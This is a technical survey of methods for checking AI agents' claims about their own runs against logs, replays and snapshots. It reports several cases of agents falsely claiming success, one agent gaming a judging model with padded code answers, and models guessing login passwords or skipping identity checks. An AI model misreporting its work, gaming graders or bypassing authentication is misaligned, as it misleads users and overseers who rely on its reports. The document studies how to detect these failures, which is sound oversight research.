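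ToolSandbox saves a snapshot of all its databases at every turn. The checker gives each pair of milestone and snapshot a similarity between 0 and 1. It compares them field by field, strictly for a phone number and loosely for the wording of a text, and combines the results with a geometric mean, so a 0 in one field makes the whole similarity 0. Then it assigns every milestone to a turn. Of all the assignments that respect the required order, it keeps the one with the highest average similarity:

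score = max over f of (1/m) × Σ sim(vᵢ, f(vᵢ))

Here m is the number of milestones, vᵢ is the i-th milestone, and f(vᵢ) is the snapshot that f assigns to it. The checker scores the minefields the same way, and if that score is not 0, the agent gets 0 for the task.

Suppose someone wrote three milestones for the invented run. Milestone A requires parser.py to contain the repair, and B requires config.py to contain the setting's new name. Milestone C requires a test run in which everything passes, and it must come after both A and B. To keep the example simple, every similarity is 0 or 1, and no two milestones may share a step.

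| Milestone | Step 5 | Step 8 | Step 12 | Step 15 | Step 17 | Step 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: parser repaired | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: setting renamed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: tests pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the ordering rule, the checker could assign A to step 8, C to step 12 and B to step 15, for an average similarity of 1. The rule forbids this because C would come before B. If C stays at step 12, B has to move to an earlier step, and if B stays at step 15, C has to move to a later one. Either move lowers one similarity to 0, so the best average is 2/3.

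The agent loses a third of the score because it never tested the renamed setting, which seems right. But the two best assignments tie, so the score doesn't show whether the rename or the test run is at fault. A matcher also has to accept or reject each claim as a whole, so it would have to turn each claim into its own small set of milestones and accept the claim only if the score were 1.

A milestone about a state has to match at only one turn. If the agent had renamed the setting at step 15 and changed it back at step 16, milestone B would still have matched at step 15, as in any-step matching. ToolSandbox addresses this with a similarity measure that checks whether a given database changed between two milestones. For "the tests still pass", the milestones could be the passing run and the final state, with the condition that no source file changed between them. This still-valid matching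 would reject the claim here because of the edit to config.py.

Lu and colleagues note that writing milestones takes many attempts and close knowledge of the tools. Writing them to check an agent's report would be harder still, because nobody knows what the agent will claim until it has made the claims.

### Gaia2: matching every change to a reference run

The verifier in *Gaia2* looks only at write actions, meaning those that change something, because agents can reasonably look things up in different ways. For each task, human annotators record the smallest set of write actions that solves it, and which of these depend on which. The verifier then compares the agent's run with this reference:

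1. It checks that the agent used each write tool as many times as the reference does.
2. It takes the reference actions in an order that respects their dependencies and looks for an equivalent agent action for each. Fields such as an email's ID must be identical, while a language model judges free text.
3. It checks that everything an action depends on has a match earlier in the agent's run.
4. If the reference sets a delay of more than one second, it checks that the agent acted no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

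Suppose the user wants the agent to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. The verifier would accept an order placed between 175 and 205 seconds after the messages. The same timestamps could show whether the claim "I waited three minutes before ordering the cab" is true.

The researchers used 450 runs they had labeled by hand to compare the verifier with a language model that received the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt.

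| | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaia2* verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A precision of 0.53 means that nearly half of the runs the language model accepted were failures. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B, so the improvement came from the structure around the model. This is a good reason to give a matcher explicit rules instead of asking a model to read the whole log, but the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ordering rules and how much from comparing arguments exactly.

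The researchers argue that checking each write in turn is equivalent to comparing the states after each write. This method can therefore distinguish an agent that put a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrected it from one that got it right the first time. Final-state matching can't tell them apart because both calendars end up the same.

The verifier would be too strict for the invented run. The agent created and deleted debug.log, so unless the reference run did the same, the counts in the first check would differ and the agent would fail. That strictness makes sense on a phone, where an unwanted message can't be unsent, but most users of a coding agent don't care about a temporary file.

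*Gaia2* also treats a message to the user as a write action, so the verifier grades some of what the agent says. But it compares the message with the annotators' version, not with the events of the run. In training, one agent learned to exploit this comparison on search tasks, where the answer is the only write action. It filled its answer with complicated code that led the judging model to accept it. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the message.

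The most useful part of *Gaia2* for checking reports may be its event log, which timestamps every event, including those the agent didn't cause, such as an incoming email. A similar log for the invented run would include a colleague's edit to config.py.

### Temporal logic from the beginning

In ToolSandbox and Gaia2, someone has to prepare each task by hand. Temporal logic is a general way to write claims about order so that a program can check any such claim against any run. Each formula is true or false at a particular step.

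The simplest formulas are atoms, such as "a build succeeds at this step", which in the invented run is true at step 12 and false at every other step. Atoms combine with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then). The operators below connect one step with others. They follow the definitions in *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), which presents a computer game where players must satisfy such formulas.

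| Formula | True at step i if |
|---|---|
| F p ("eventually") | p is true at step i or a later step |
| G p ("always") | p is true at step i and every later step |
| X p ("next") | there is a next step, and p is true there |
| p U q ("until") | q is true at step i or a later step, and p is true at every step from i until just before that |
| O p ("once") | p is true at step i or an earlier step |
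| H p ("historically") | p is true at step i and every earlier step |
| p S q ("since") | q is true at step i or an earlier step, and p is true at every step after that, up to and including i |

The last three refer to earlier steps, which suits a report because the agent writes it after the run ends. "Once" also captures the difference between an event claim and a state claim, because if O p is true at some step, it stays true at every later step.

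Many rules can be written to look either forward or backward in time. Xiaowei Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives an example from telephone customer service. If the agent has seen a record showing that the contract for a line has ended, it must not restore the line. The forward version of this rule is G(ended → G ¬restore), and the backward version is G(restore → ¬O ended). The two always agree on a finished run, but a program can apply the backward version at the moment the agent tries to restore a line, because that version depends only on what has already happened.

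Forward and backward operators can express the same properties of finite runs. But *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that translating a formula from one kind to the other can make it exponentially longer in the worst case.

### Four claims as formulas

To evaluate claims about the invented run, a matcher needs to know where each atom is true:

- *built*: a build succeeds (step 12)
- *passed*: every test passes in a test run (step 12)
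- *edit*: the source code changes (steps 8 and 15)
- *config*: the agent changes config.py (step 15)
- *created* and *deleted*: the agent creates or deletes debug.log (steps 4 and 17)
- *exists*: debug.log exists just after the step (steps 4 to 16)

| Claim | Formula | Evaluated at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The build succeeded" | O built | Step 20 | True |
| "The tests passed after the last edit" | (¬edit) S passed | Step 20 | False |
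| "debug.log existed until I deleted it" | F(created ∧ (exists U deleted)) | Step 1 | True |
| "I never changed the configuration" | H ¬config | Step 20 | False |

The first formula is the literal reading of the sentence, and step 12 makes it true.

The second requires a passing test run with no edit at any later step. The only passing run is at step 12, and the edit at step 15 rules it out. With *edit* replaced by "something the claim depends on changes", the same formula expresses still-valid matching. If the agent had never edited anything, the formula would be true even though there was no last edit. Adding "∧ O edit" fixes this.

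The third formula has to start from when the file is created. The file exists from step 4 through step 16, and the agent deletes it at step 17. The formula "exists U deleted" alone would be false at step 1, because the file did not exist yet.

The fourth is false because of step 15.

These formulas are easy to get wrong. Suppose someone puts the negation in the second formula outside the brackets and writes ¬(edit S passed). At step 20, "edit S passed" is true only if every step after the passing run is an edit. Step 13 only reads a file, so "edit S passed" is false and its negation is true. The matcher would then accept the claim that the tests passed after the last edit.

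The fourth formula is easy to get wrong in a similar way. At step 20, G ¬config covers only that step, so the matcher would wrongly report that the agent never changed the configuration. The mistake is easy to miss because "always" seems a natural translation of "never", and G ¬config gives the right answer at step 1.

### What AgentLTL can express

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic to check whether agents follow procedures. Its language has the forward operators X, F, G and U and two variants of "until", but lacks the past operators "once", "historically" and "since".

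A matcher can work around this by rewriting the claim about the last edit as F(passed ∧ ¬X F edit), evaluated at step 1. This formula means that the tests pass at some step and no edit follows.

The atoms are a bigger problem. The paper's appendix defines an atom such as "the agent called this tool" as true if the call occurs anywhere in the run, regardless of the step at which the program is evaluating the formula. If *passed* and *edit* worked this way, both would be true at every step of the invented run. The last step has no next step, so "X F edit" is false there, its negation is true, and the whole formula is satisfied. If the atoms are true only at the steps where their events occur, the formula is false, as it should be.

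Elkoussy and Perez's example has the same problem. They write the rule that a citation must eventually follow every search as G(search → F cite). If "search" and "cite" are ordinary atoms about calls, the formula would also accept an agent that cited first and searched afterward.

The language can express order in other ways. It can compare the first calls to two tools, but the claim is about the last edit. It can also compare numbered calls. The rule "the second edit came before the second test run" is false in the invented run, since the edit was at step 15 and the test run at step 12. However, whoever writes the rule has to know how many edits there were. This works in AgentLTL's benchmark, where a program derives the rules from a reference run, but not for an arbitrary report. The remaining option is a custom atom, written in code, that takes the current step into account.

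Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, avoid this problem by evaluating every atom separately at each event. One atom tests whether the model's output matches a text pattern, so a rule could apply whenever the agent writes "all tests pass", even mid-run. Their system also separates provisional verdicts from permanent ones. At step 12, for example, "I have not changed config.py" is true so far, but a later edit could still break a rule against changing it. A language model drafts the formulas, and the system translates each one back into English for a person to review, which might catch a misplaced negation.

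### Compliance as a training reward

AgentLTL turns a set of rules into a score by giving each rule a weight:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) ÷ (weight of all the rules)

A rule about the overall order of calls has weight 4, and one about the order of two particular calls has weight 3. A rule about the exact arguments of a call has weight 1, so that one arithmetic mistake early in a task doesn't ruin the score. If an agent faced one rule of each kind and broke only the rule about overall order, it would score 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

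Elkoussy and Perez first tested seven models without any further training, and the models did worst on order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order, but a reward based only on the answer would have given full marks to the 94.4% of runs in which it answered correctly. Some models sent calls together when the procedure required them one at a time.

They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 300 tasks of three to seven tool calls each. The tools did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names such as "tool_a". The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforced the attempts that scored better than the others. Half of the reward depended on compliance, a quarter on the answer, and a quarter on how closely the calls matched those in the reference run.

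| Test set | Tasks | Compliance, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures, new numbers | 83 | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Unfamiliar procedures | 39 | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Unfamiliar tool names | 39 | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls also fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The gains on unfamiliar procedures suggest that the model learned more than particular sequences of calls. Accuracy stayed at 0% on tasks with branches inside nested loops. These figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, and the reward had three parts, so they don't show how much the rules about order contributed.

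They also don't show that the model became more honest. The final answer in these tasks was a number, so there was no report to check. A model could follow a procedure perfectly and then describe it wrongly without lowering its measured compliance.

In a separate experiment that came closer to checking reports, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where functions and classes were defined in Python projects. They tested whether every file path, identifier and number in the answer appeared in some tool output. Refusals passed automatically because they contained nothing to look up. The check also does not account for when a value appeared. If an agent changes a limit from 200 to 150 and then reports that it is now 200, the false claim passes because 200 appeared in an earlier tool output.

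### GroundEval: a limit on how late the evidence can be

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests agents that search the records of a simulated company, and limits the evidence they may use by date. In one example, the question is whether an employee called Morgan could have known on March 5 that a customer, Acme, was likely to leave. A document dated March 12 lists Acme as a risk. An agent that bases its answer on that document has used evidence that didn't exist on March 5, and GroundEval counts this as a violation even if the answer is correct. It multiplies the agent's score by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of violations across the agent's tool calls, so a 50% violation rate cuts the score to a quarter.

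A limit like this would stop a failed build at step 20 from counting against the claim "the build worked when I ran the tests". But it wouldn't exclude evidence that is too old, so it would let the build at step 12 support the claim "the build passes" at step 20.

A strict date limit also works better for checking what someone could have known than for checking what was true. In the database case described by Yang and colleagues, for example, it would have excluded the later rereading that exposed the agent's error. A matcher could therefore use the strict limit to check whether the agent had evidence for a claim, and a looser one to check whether the claim was true.

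When an agent claims that something did not happen, GroundEval also requires it to have searched the places where evidence of the event would be. In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that Jamie, an employee, had not created a certain kind of page on a given day. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. Two other language models, which saw only the question and the answer, rated the answer 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1. They could not know what the agent had searched, so their ratings show the danger of judging a report without the record more than any weakness of the models. A matcher that checks the claim "I never changed the configuration" must likewise search the places where evidence of a change would be.

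The results are of little use for estimating how often agents use evidence that is too late. Flynt tested one model on 96 questions, 30 of them about what a person could have known. The violation rate on those 30 was 12.4%, but Flynt attributes the violations to records that the person's role didn't allow them to see.

### What the log has to record

All of these methods depend on what somebody chose to log. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) describe a rule that no agent may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires the resource and passes the work to a second agent, which acquires it too. The log could place the first agent's release before the second agent starts, which satisfies the rule, or after the second agent finishes, which breaks it, although both logs describe the same run. In the invented run, step 12 runs the build and the tests together,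 so if the log has one entry for both, a matcher can't confirm that the tests ran after the build.

AgentLTL logs the name, arguments and result of each tool call, in order. This is enough to check a claim like "the build succeeded", but not every claim about a state. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example from customer service, where the calls may not show whether an order can still be changed. Its rules can therefore also query the tool's own data. Huang adds that a record can differ from the fact behind it. An agent may read that a contract has ended when it has since been renewed, and the log would then contain the outdated information.

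The four claims need increasingly complete records:

| Claim | What the log must contain | What an incomplete log could hide |
|---|---|---|
| "The build succeeded" | The build command and its actual result | A failure that the agent summarized as a success |
| "The tests passed after the last edit" | Every test run and every edit, in order | An edit made by a script or another person |
| "debug.log existed until I deleted it" | The files present after each step, or every creation and deletion | Another program briefly removing the file |
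| "I never changed the configuration" | Every change to the configuration and who made it | A change that the agent later undid |

File digests can fill some of these gaps with little computation, but comparing only the first and last digests of config.py would miss a change that the agent made and then reversed. Taking a digest after every step would reveal the change, but not whether the agent or a colleague made it.

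If nobody tried to build the program at step 10, a matcher needs the files as they were at that step to find out whether it would have built. ToolSandbox can copy its whole state at every turn because its databases are small. A software project, with its installed packages and running services, may be too large to copy this often.

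## Rebuilding an earlier state to check a claim: replay on TerminalBench 2.1

If nobody saved the files at step 12, a checker may still be able to rebuild them by replay. It starts a fresh copy of the environment as it was before the run, reruns the agent's recorded commands in order, and stops at that step. It can then run new tests on the rebuilt state.

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) used replay to study how well agents check their own work. They ran ten models three times each on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands into a terminal. The benchmark grades only the final state of a run, but the researchers also wanted to know whether the agent's first complete solution was correct. The agent had often changed that solution by the end of the run.

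### From a log to a graded state

Their method has five steps:

1. Three language models read the task and the log, without seeing the grade. Each marks the tool call after which the environment first holds a complete solution, meaning one the agent could have submitted, right or wrong.
2. The same models record whether the agent then checked that solution, and whether its first round of checks exposed an error, exposed none or gave no usable result.
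3. A majority vote settles disagreements. Where there is no majority, the answer of one chosen model counts.
4. A program starts a fresh environment and reruns the recorded commands, up to and including the marked call.
5. The benchmark's official grader scores the rebuilt state.

In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that addition gives the same result in either order and compile it with the proof checker Coq. The agent wrote a full proof in one call, so the first complete solution is the state just after that call. The grader failed it. The agent then tried to compile the proof, got an error, corrected the faulty part and compiled it, and the final state passed. The claim "the proof compiles" would have been false if checked against the first complete solution, but true by the end of the run.

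### First solutions and final ones

| Measure | Average over ten models |
|---|---|
| First solutions that were correct | 31.93% |
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% |
| Wrong first solutions in which the agent's checks exposed an error | 61.43% |
| First solutions that passed the agent's checks and were in fact correct | 51.52% of those that passed |
| Exposed errors that the agent had repaired by the end | 49.36% |
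| Final solutions that were correct | 57.34% |

Passing the agents' checks was weak evidence that a solution was correct, mainly because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 would be correct, and the checks passed 90% of correct solutions, or about 29. The checks exposed errors in 61% of the 68 wrong ones, so about 26 wrong solutions would also pass. Just over half of the passing solutions would be correct. That share was 64% for GPT-5.5, which got 49% of its first solutions right, and 30% for Qwen3.5-9B, which got 12% right.

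"Passed" also covers weak checks, such as confirming that a file exists when the task requires much more. So the 51.52% does not mean that solutions that pass a thorough test suite are correct only about half the time.

Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first and final solutions, with gains for individual models ranging from 14.6 to 36.5 points. If an agent reported, "My first version already met all the requirements," and a checker tested this on the final state, it would accept a false claim in every run where the agent had repaired a wrong first version. In the same runs, a checker that tested "the program meets all the requirements" on the first solution would reject a true claim.

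The gain is the share of runs that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, so the grades of the two states must have differed in at least about a quarter of the runs. That figure is approximate because the first-solution accuracy appears to cover only the runs that the researchers managed to replay, while the final accuracy covers all of them.

Luo and colleagues also used first solutions to train smaller models. Just after a smaller model reached its first solution, a stronger model took over to check and repair the work, and the smaller model learned from these continuations. Luo and colleagues told the stronger model to accept existing evidence only if it came from "after the last relevant modification", which is the rule of still-valid matching. Training raised the smaller models' accuracy by 9.7 to 16.9 points, and fewer than 2% of their runs went from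 right to wrong. The researchers measured task success, so the gain does not show that the models' reports became more accurate.

### Solutions that agents reached and then lost

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed repairs of real software in which the agent had edited the correct functions but delivered an incorrect patch. In 97 of these, the agent made an edit that closely resembled the reference patch (the fix written by the project's own developers), then damaged or replaced that edit a median of six steps later.

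In five of the 97 cases, the earlier edit matched the reference patch apart from details such as spacing. In one of these, Qwen3-32B was repairing a bug in Django. At turn 34 it added a missing check before the code applied a length limit, which was the whole fix. Fourteen steps later, it made the same change again but replaced a larger block of code, which deleted an unrelated line that the program needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

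The researchers submitted the five earlier edits to the benchmark's test suite, and all five passed. A checkpoint saved at the right moment would therefore have let each of these runs pass. But no agent ran with such a checkpoint, and the researchers used the reference patch to find the right moment. Without that patch, a system would have to test each edit as the agent made it, which Kim and colleagues estimate could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

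Five cases out of 914 is a small share, but the count leaves out correct fixes that differ from the reference. The hidden tests that Cim and colleagues ran would have detected those too. A checker that has only the delivered code can't distinguish an agent that lost a correct fix from one that never had one.

### Errors in locating the step

Replay is only useful if the checker stops at the right place. The three models that Luo and colleagues used marked exactly the same boundary in 74.29% of runs. Compared with human-reviewed labels on 20 runs, the models were 77–87% accurate on whether a solution existed, whether the agent checked it and how the check turned out, but this comparison didn't cover the exact step.

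One call could change the grade in the Coq run. The task required a compiled file as well as a proof, and the agent hadn't compiled anything at the marked boundary. Even a correct proof might have failed there, depending on what the grader checks. If other tasks have the same problem, the table's accuracy for first solutions is too low and the 25.4-point gain is too high.

Judges do much worse when the question is vaguer. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked models to mark the first mistake in coding runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 chose the same step in only 21 of 57 runs. Two GPT-6 models agreed in 52, but they were closely related, so they may tend to make the same choices. The researchers then restarted the agent many times from just before and just after 95 of the marked steps. At 64 of them, the agent's chance of success did not fall,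 so whatever the judges had noticed there probably did not cause the agent to fail.

Claims in a report are often easier to locate than mistakes, because they name an event. A program can find "the build" at step 12 by searching the log for the build command. Choosing a slightly wrong step is also harmless if nothing relevant changed in between. In the invented run, stopping at step 13 or 14 would give the same result as stopping at step 12, but stopping at step 15 would give the opposite result.

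Replay can stop only between logged commands. If the agent had renamed the setting and run the build in a single command, a checker would have to split that command to see the state after the rename but before the build.

### How closely a replay has to match

Luo and colleagues attempted 2,549 replays and excluded the 51 (2%) that produced no valid grade. This loss is small, but a valid grade means only that the replay finished and the grader returned a result. The researchers don't report comparing the output of each rerun command with the original output.

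Shen and colleagues did make that comparison after every command, checking its output, its exit code and the set of changed files against the record. They ignored details such as times and temporary file names, and rejected a run at the first difference. Only 70 of 94 runs (74%) passed, even though the agents had no network access. The rest had printed values that change from one execution to the next.

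Many of those rejected runs may still have had the right files. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared ways of rebuilding failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Under a strict check, the methods differed by 26 cases. When the researchers compared only the databases and the grader's results, four differences remained, and one case was not measured. They warn against concluding that the looser check is better, because it omits relationships in the state that matter if the agent continues from there.

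For checking a claim, the comparison should cover whatever the claim depends on. A different running time in the test output doesn't affect the claim "all 48 tests passed", but a different version of a package might. If something relevant differs, the checker hasn't rebuilt the state the claim is about and should return "undetermined".

Logs can also contain too little information to rebuild an earlier state reliably. *Terminal-Universe* (2026), which turns old logs into new practice environments, can directly recover only the files that the agent touched, and only parts of those if the log cut off the output. Kim and colleagues couldn't tell whether 25 edits that nearly matched the reference patch were correct, because their reconstructed patches lacked line numbers and often failed to apply cleanly.

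### Saving snapshots as the run proceeds

A system can save a state when it occurs instead of rebuilding it later. A snapshot of the files is enough to check many claims, but checking "the server is running" also requires a snapshot of the memory of running programs. Some tools now save both.

| | Replay | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Cost during the run | Keeping a full log | Storage, memory and a short pause for each snapshot |
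| Cost of a later check | Rerunning every command up to the step | Restoring the snapshot, which is usually much faster |
| Clocks | Commands see the new date and run at a different pace | Old files survive, but restored programs see the new date |
| Randomness | Results can differ unless the log has the random seed | Past results survive, but later ones can differ |
| Outside services | Calls need recorded responses | The service's own state is missing |

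*DeltaBox* (2026) takes snapshots while the agent waits for its language model to respond, so they add little delay, and restores them within milliseconds. The saved programs still occupy memory, and when memory runs short, the system can keep fewer snapshots and replay the missing steps. Shen and colleagues similarly saved an image every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that, then replayed from the nearest earlier image to reach the steps in between.

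Timing is a particular problem for replay. A build that passed in September can fail in December because a security certificate has expired. Replay also omits the pauses in which the model chose its next action. If the agent started a server and used it 20 seconds later, the server may not be ready when a replay sends the next command immediately.

Outside services are difficult for both methods. Rerunning a command that sends an email would send the email again, and a query to a live website may return something new. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes logging every outside response and returning the stored copy during replay, after checking that the request is the same, so unpredictable behavior in the live service doesn't affect the replay. But the log contains only responses to requests the agent made. If the agent never checked whether a payment had cleared, neither replay nor a snapshot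 of the agent's own machine can show whether it had.

A machine can behave differently after it is restored, even from a complete snapshot. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes snapshots that include a browser's memory, but restoring them closes the browser's network connections. The researchers test whether the screen and the task's grade are the same before and after restoring, and they say a match doesn't prove the states are identical.

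### A judge that reads recorded screens

Another kind of record takes fewer resources because it stores what was visible at each step instead of a machine that a checker could restart. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave a language model such records for 150 runs of agents using a desktop computer. The model's task was to find harm rather than check reports, but a matcher could use the same tools. They let the model read the text on the screen at any step, list what had changed between two steps, and inspect the files that existed before the run began.

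Each numbered step records the screen as it was before the agent acted. A matcher that looked up step 12 in such a record of the invented run would see the machine before the build, and would have to open step 13 to see the result. After the last action there is no next decision, so the recording has a screenshot of the final state but not the text of the screen. The judge therefore has only that screenshot for checking most of a closing report, which mainly describes the final state.

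In a separate set of tests, the judge inspected a live file system after the run. It missed the harm in one case because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. Final-state matching has the same problem with debug.log. In another case, the judge looked before the harmful effect had appeared.

Unexpectedly, the judge gathered less evidence when it was also given the agent's own account, meaning its reasoning and actions. On the 150 desktop runs, it made an average of 7.4 calls to gather evidence, compared with 18.5 when it had only the recorded states. Setia and colleagues caught more harm by running one judge on the states and another on the account, and raising an alarm if either found harm. This caught 77% of the harmful runs, compared with 69% for one judge with both kinds of evidence. But it also raised false alarms on 15 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for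 the judge given only the account. For checking reports, the drop in evidence gathering is a reason to test the rebuilt state before showing a model the agent's explanation of it.

### Replaying the invented run at steps 12 and 18

To replay the invented run, a checker needs the project as it was before step 1, the full text of each edit, and the same versions of the tools and packages. It can then proceed as follows:

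1. Rerun steps 1 to 12 in a fresh environment and compare each result with the log. At step 5, two of the 48 tests should fail. At step 12, the build and all the tests should pass.
2. Save this state, and inspect a copy of it so that the inspection can't alter the original.
3. Continue from the saved state through step 18, where the linter should again find nothing.
4. Copy the new state, delete the files left over from the old build, and build the program from scratch.

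| Check on the rebuilt state | After step 12 | After step 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program build? | Yes | No |
| Does parser.py contain the repair? | Yes | Yes |
| Which name does the setting have in config.py? | The old one | The new one |
| Does debug.log exist? | Yes | No |

The agent never built the program after step 15, so the failed build in the last column is new evidence. The steps after 18 change nothing, so the failed build contradicts "the build still works" at step 20. The passing build in the middle column supports "the build succeeded". Deleting the old build's files matters because a build that reuses them might pass despite the renamed setting.

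Only step 15, the rename, and step 17, the deletion of debug.log, change any files between the two rebuilt states, so one more build shows which step broke the program. If the checker stops the replay after step 15 and the build already fails, the rename is responsible.

The replay may also fail at step 12, for instance because the build downloads a newer version of a package. This failure wouldn't contradict the claim "the build succeeded". If the log contains the original output of the build command, that output is still the better evidence, and the failed replay suggests that the environment has changed. If the log contains only the agent's summary of the build, the verdict should be "undetermined".

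A replay can match the log at every step and still produce the wrong state, because it leaves out any edit a colleague made during the run. If the agent never opened the edited file, the checker would need a digest of the files from the original run to detect the missing edit.

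## Rewarding reports by the final state alone: tau2-bench, AppWorld and a worked calculation

Replay lets a checker test a claim about any step, but reinforcement learning has to score very large numbers of runs, so its designers have good reason to want a method that needs less computation. The option that needs the least is to inspect the system once, after the last action, and reward a report that agrees with what the inspection finds. This works well for many claims. For example, if the agent reports that the build passes, running the build once at the end shows whether that is false.

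### False claims of success that a final check catches

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims of success with the end state on two benchmarks. In the first, tau2-bench, agents serve the simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company, and a program checks whether the database ends up as it should. Eight families of models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani searched the last message of each failed run for phrases such as "successfully" or "you're all set", and counted the run as a false success if the message contained such a phrase and did not admit failure.

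In the airline and shop tasks, 45–48% of the failures were false successes, compared with only 3% in the phone tasks. The simulated customer in the phone tasks could also check the state, which may have discouraged false claims. But the 3% is only 15 runs, and the phone tasks differ in other ways.

This method compares a message with the outcome of the whole task, not with the message's specific claim. If an agent truthfully reported a refund but forgot a required cancellation, the word search would count its true sentence as a false success. A person who read 100 of the runs labeled false successes agreed with 92 labels, so such cases were probably a minority.

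The AppWorld comparison avoids the problem of wording because each agent reports its result by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes. Tests check what the agent changed in the apps. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, and also excluded runs with no entry. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the remaining 1,879 failed runs. The models date from 2024, so this rate is weak evidence about today's agents.

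According to the counts in the paper's appendix, the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. They wrote "fail" 454 times, and all of those entries were true. With a reward of +1 for a true entry and −1 for a false one, "success" entries would have averaged −0.42, and training on that reward would probably have quickly discouraged false claims of success.

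Advani also tested whether a language model could do the same job by reading the run. The judges were scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen run of another kind. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. On tau2-bench, where the other runs were real successes, the best of five judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message. It scored 0.58 with the message included, which suggests that the agent's confident closing words misled it.

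The best judge scored 0.54 on AppWorld, but this figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge was asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the score measured how well its answers separated false successes from honest failures. The right answer is "no" for both groups, so a perfect judge would give it with equal confidence each time and score 0.5.

A simple classifier based on word counts did better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its alarms were false. It would still make a poor reward, because it learns which wording tends to accompany failure, and an agent could probably raise its score by changing only its wording.

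One developer's tests of browser agents show what a final check can catch. In 34 of 89 runs of a task to log in to a practice website, the model Llama-3.3-70B logged in, noticed the "Logout" link that proved it had succeeded, and then clicked the link. It still reported success. An any-step matcher would have accepted the claim because the agent had briefly been logged in, but a program that inspected the page after the last action rejected all 34. The developer also ran two other models 160 times on four tasks. In 91 of those runs the agent failed but reported success, and no failed run ended with a report of failure. These are one person's tests on a handful of tasks, and the failure rates varied widely between tasks.

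### What the final state leaves out

An agent can break the rules during a run and still leave the system in the right final state. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check the record of each run for violations. On tau2-bench, AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned the full reward.

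Many of the violations were minor. The most common by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Other violations matter more for checking reports. In one run, a customer asked an agent to cancel two of seven flight bookings. The agent cancelled them and earned the full reward, but it never looked the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations. Another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts without the required identity check in seven instances. If it had then told a customer, "I confirmed your identity first," that would have been false, but the account data could have looked the same.

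Rewarding a result can also reinforce a method that the result doesn't reveal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes computer tasks that opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. The scoring favored attempts in which the model guessed a common one, such as "admin". Anthropic later gave the model different tasks with a login screen, and it tried to guess the credentials in every run. Anthropic's other production models did the same, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training tasks. This example concerns actions rather than reports, but a reward for reports could similarly reinforce whatever the agent did before making a claim that happened to match the final state.

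### The reward errors, one by one

Suppose a training program checks the system after step 20 of the invented run and gives a reward of +1 for each claim the final state supports and −1 for each claim it contradicts.

The claim "I created debug.log" scores −1 because the file is gone. The agent can avoid this penalty by never mentioning the file or by leaving it on the user's disk. If it leaves the file there, a reward meant to improve the report has made the work slightly worse.

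An unchecked guess earns +1 whenever it turns out to be right. If the rename at step 15 had been harmless, "the build passes" would have earned +1 whether or not the agent ran a new build. Because the program scores only whether a claim is right, agents have less reason to check.

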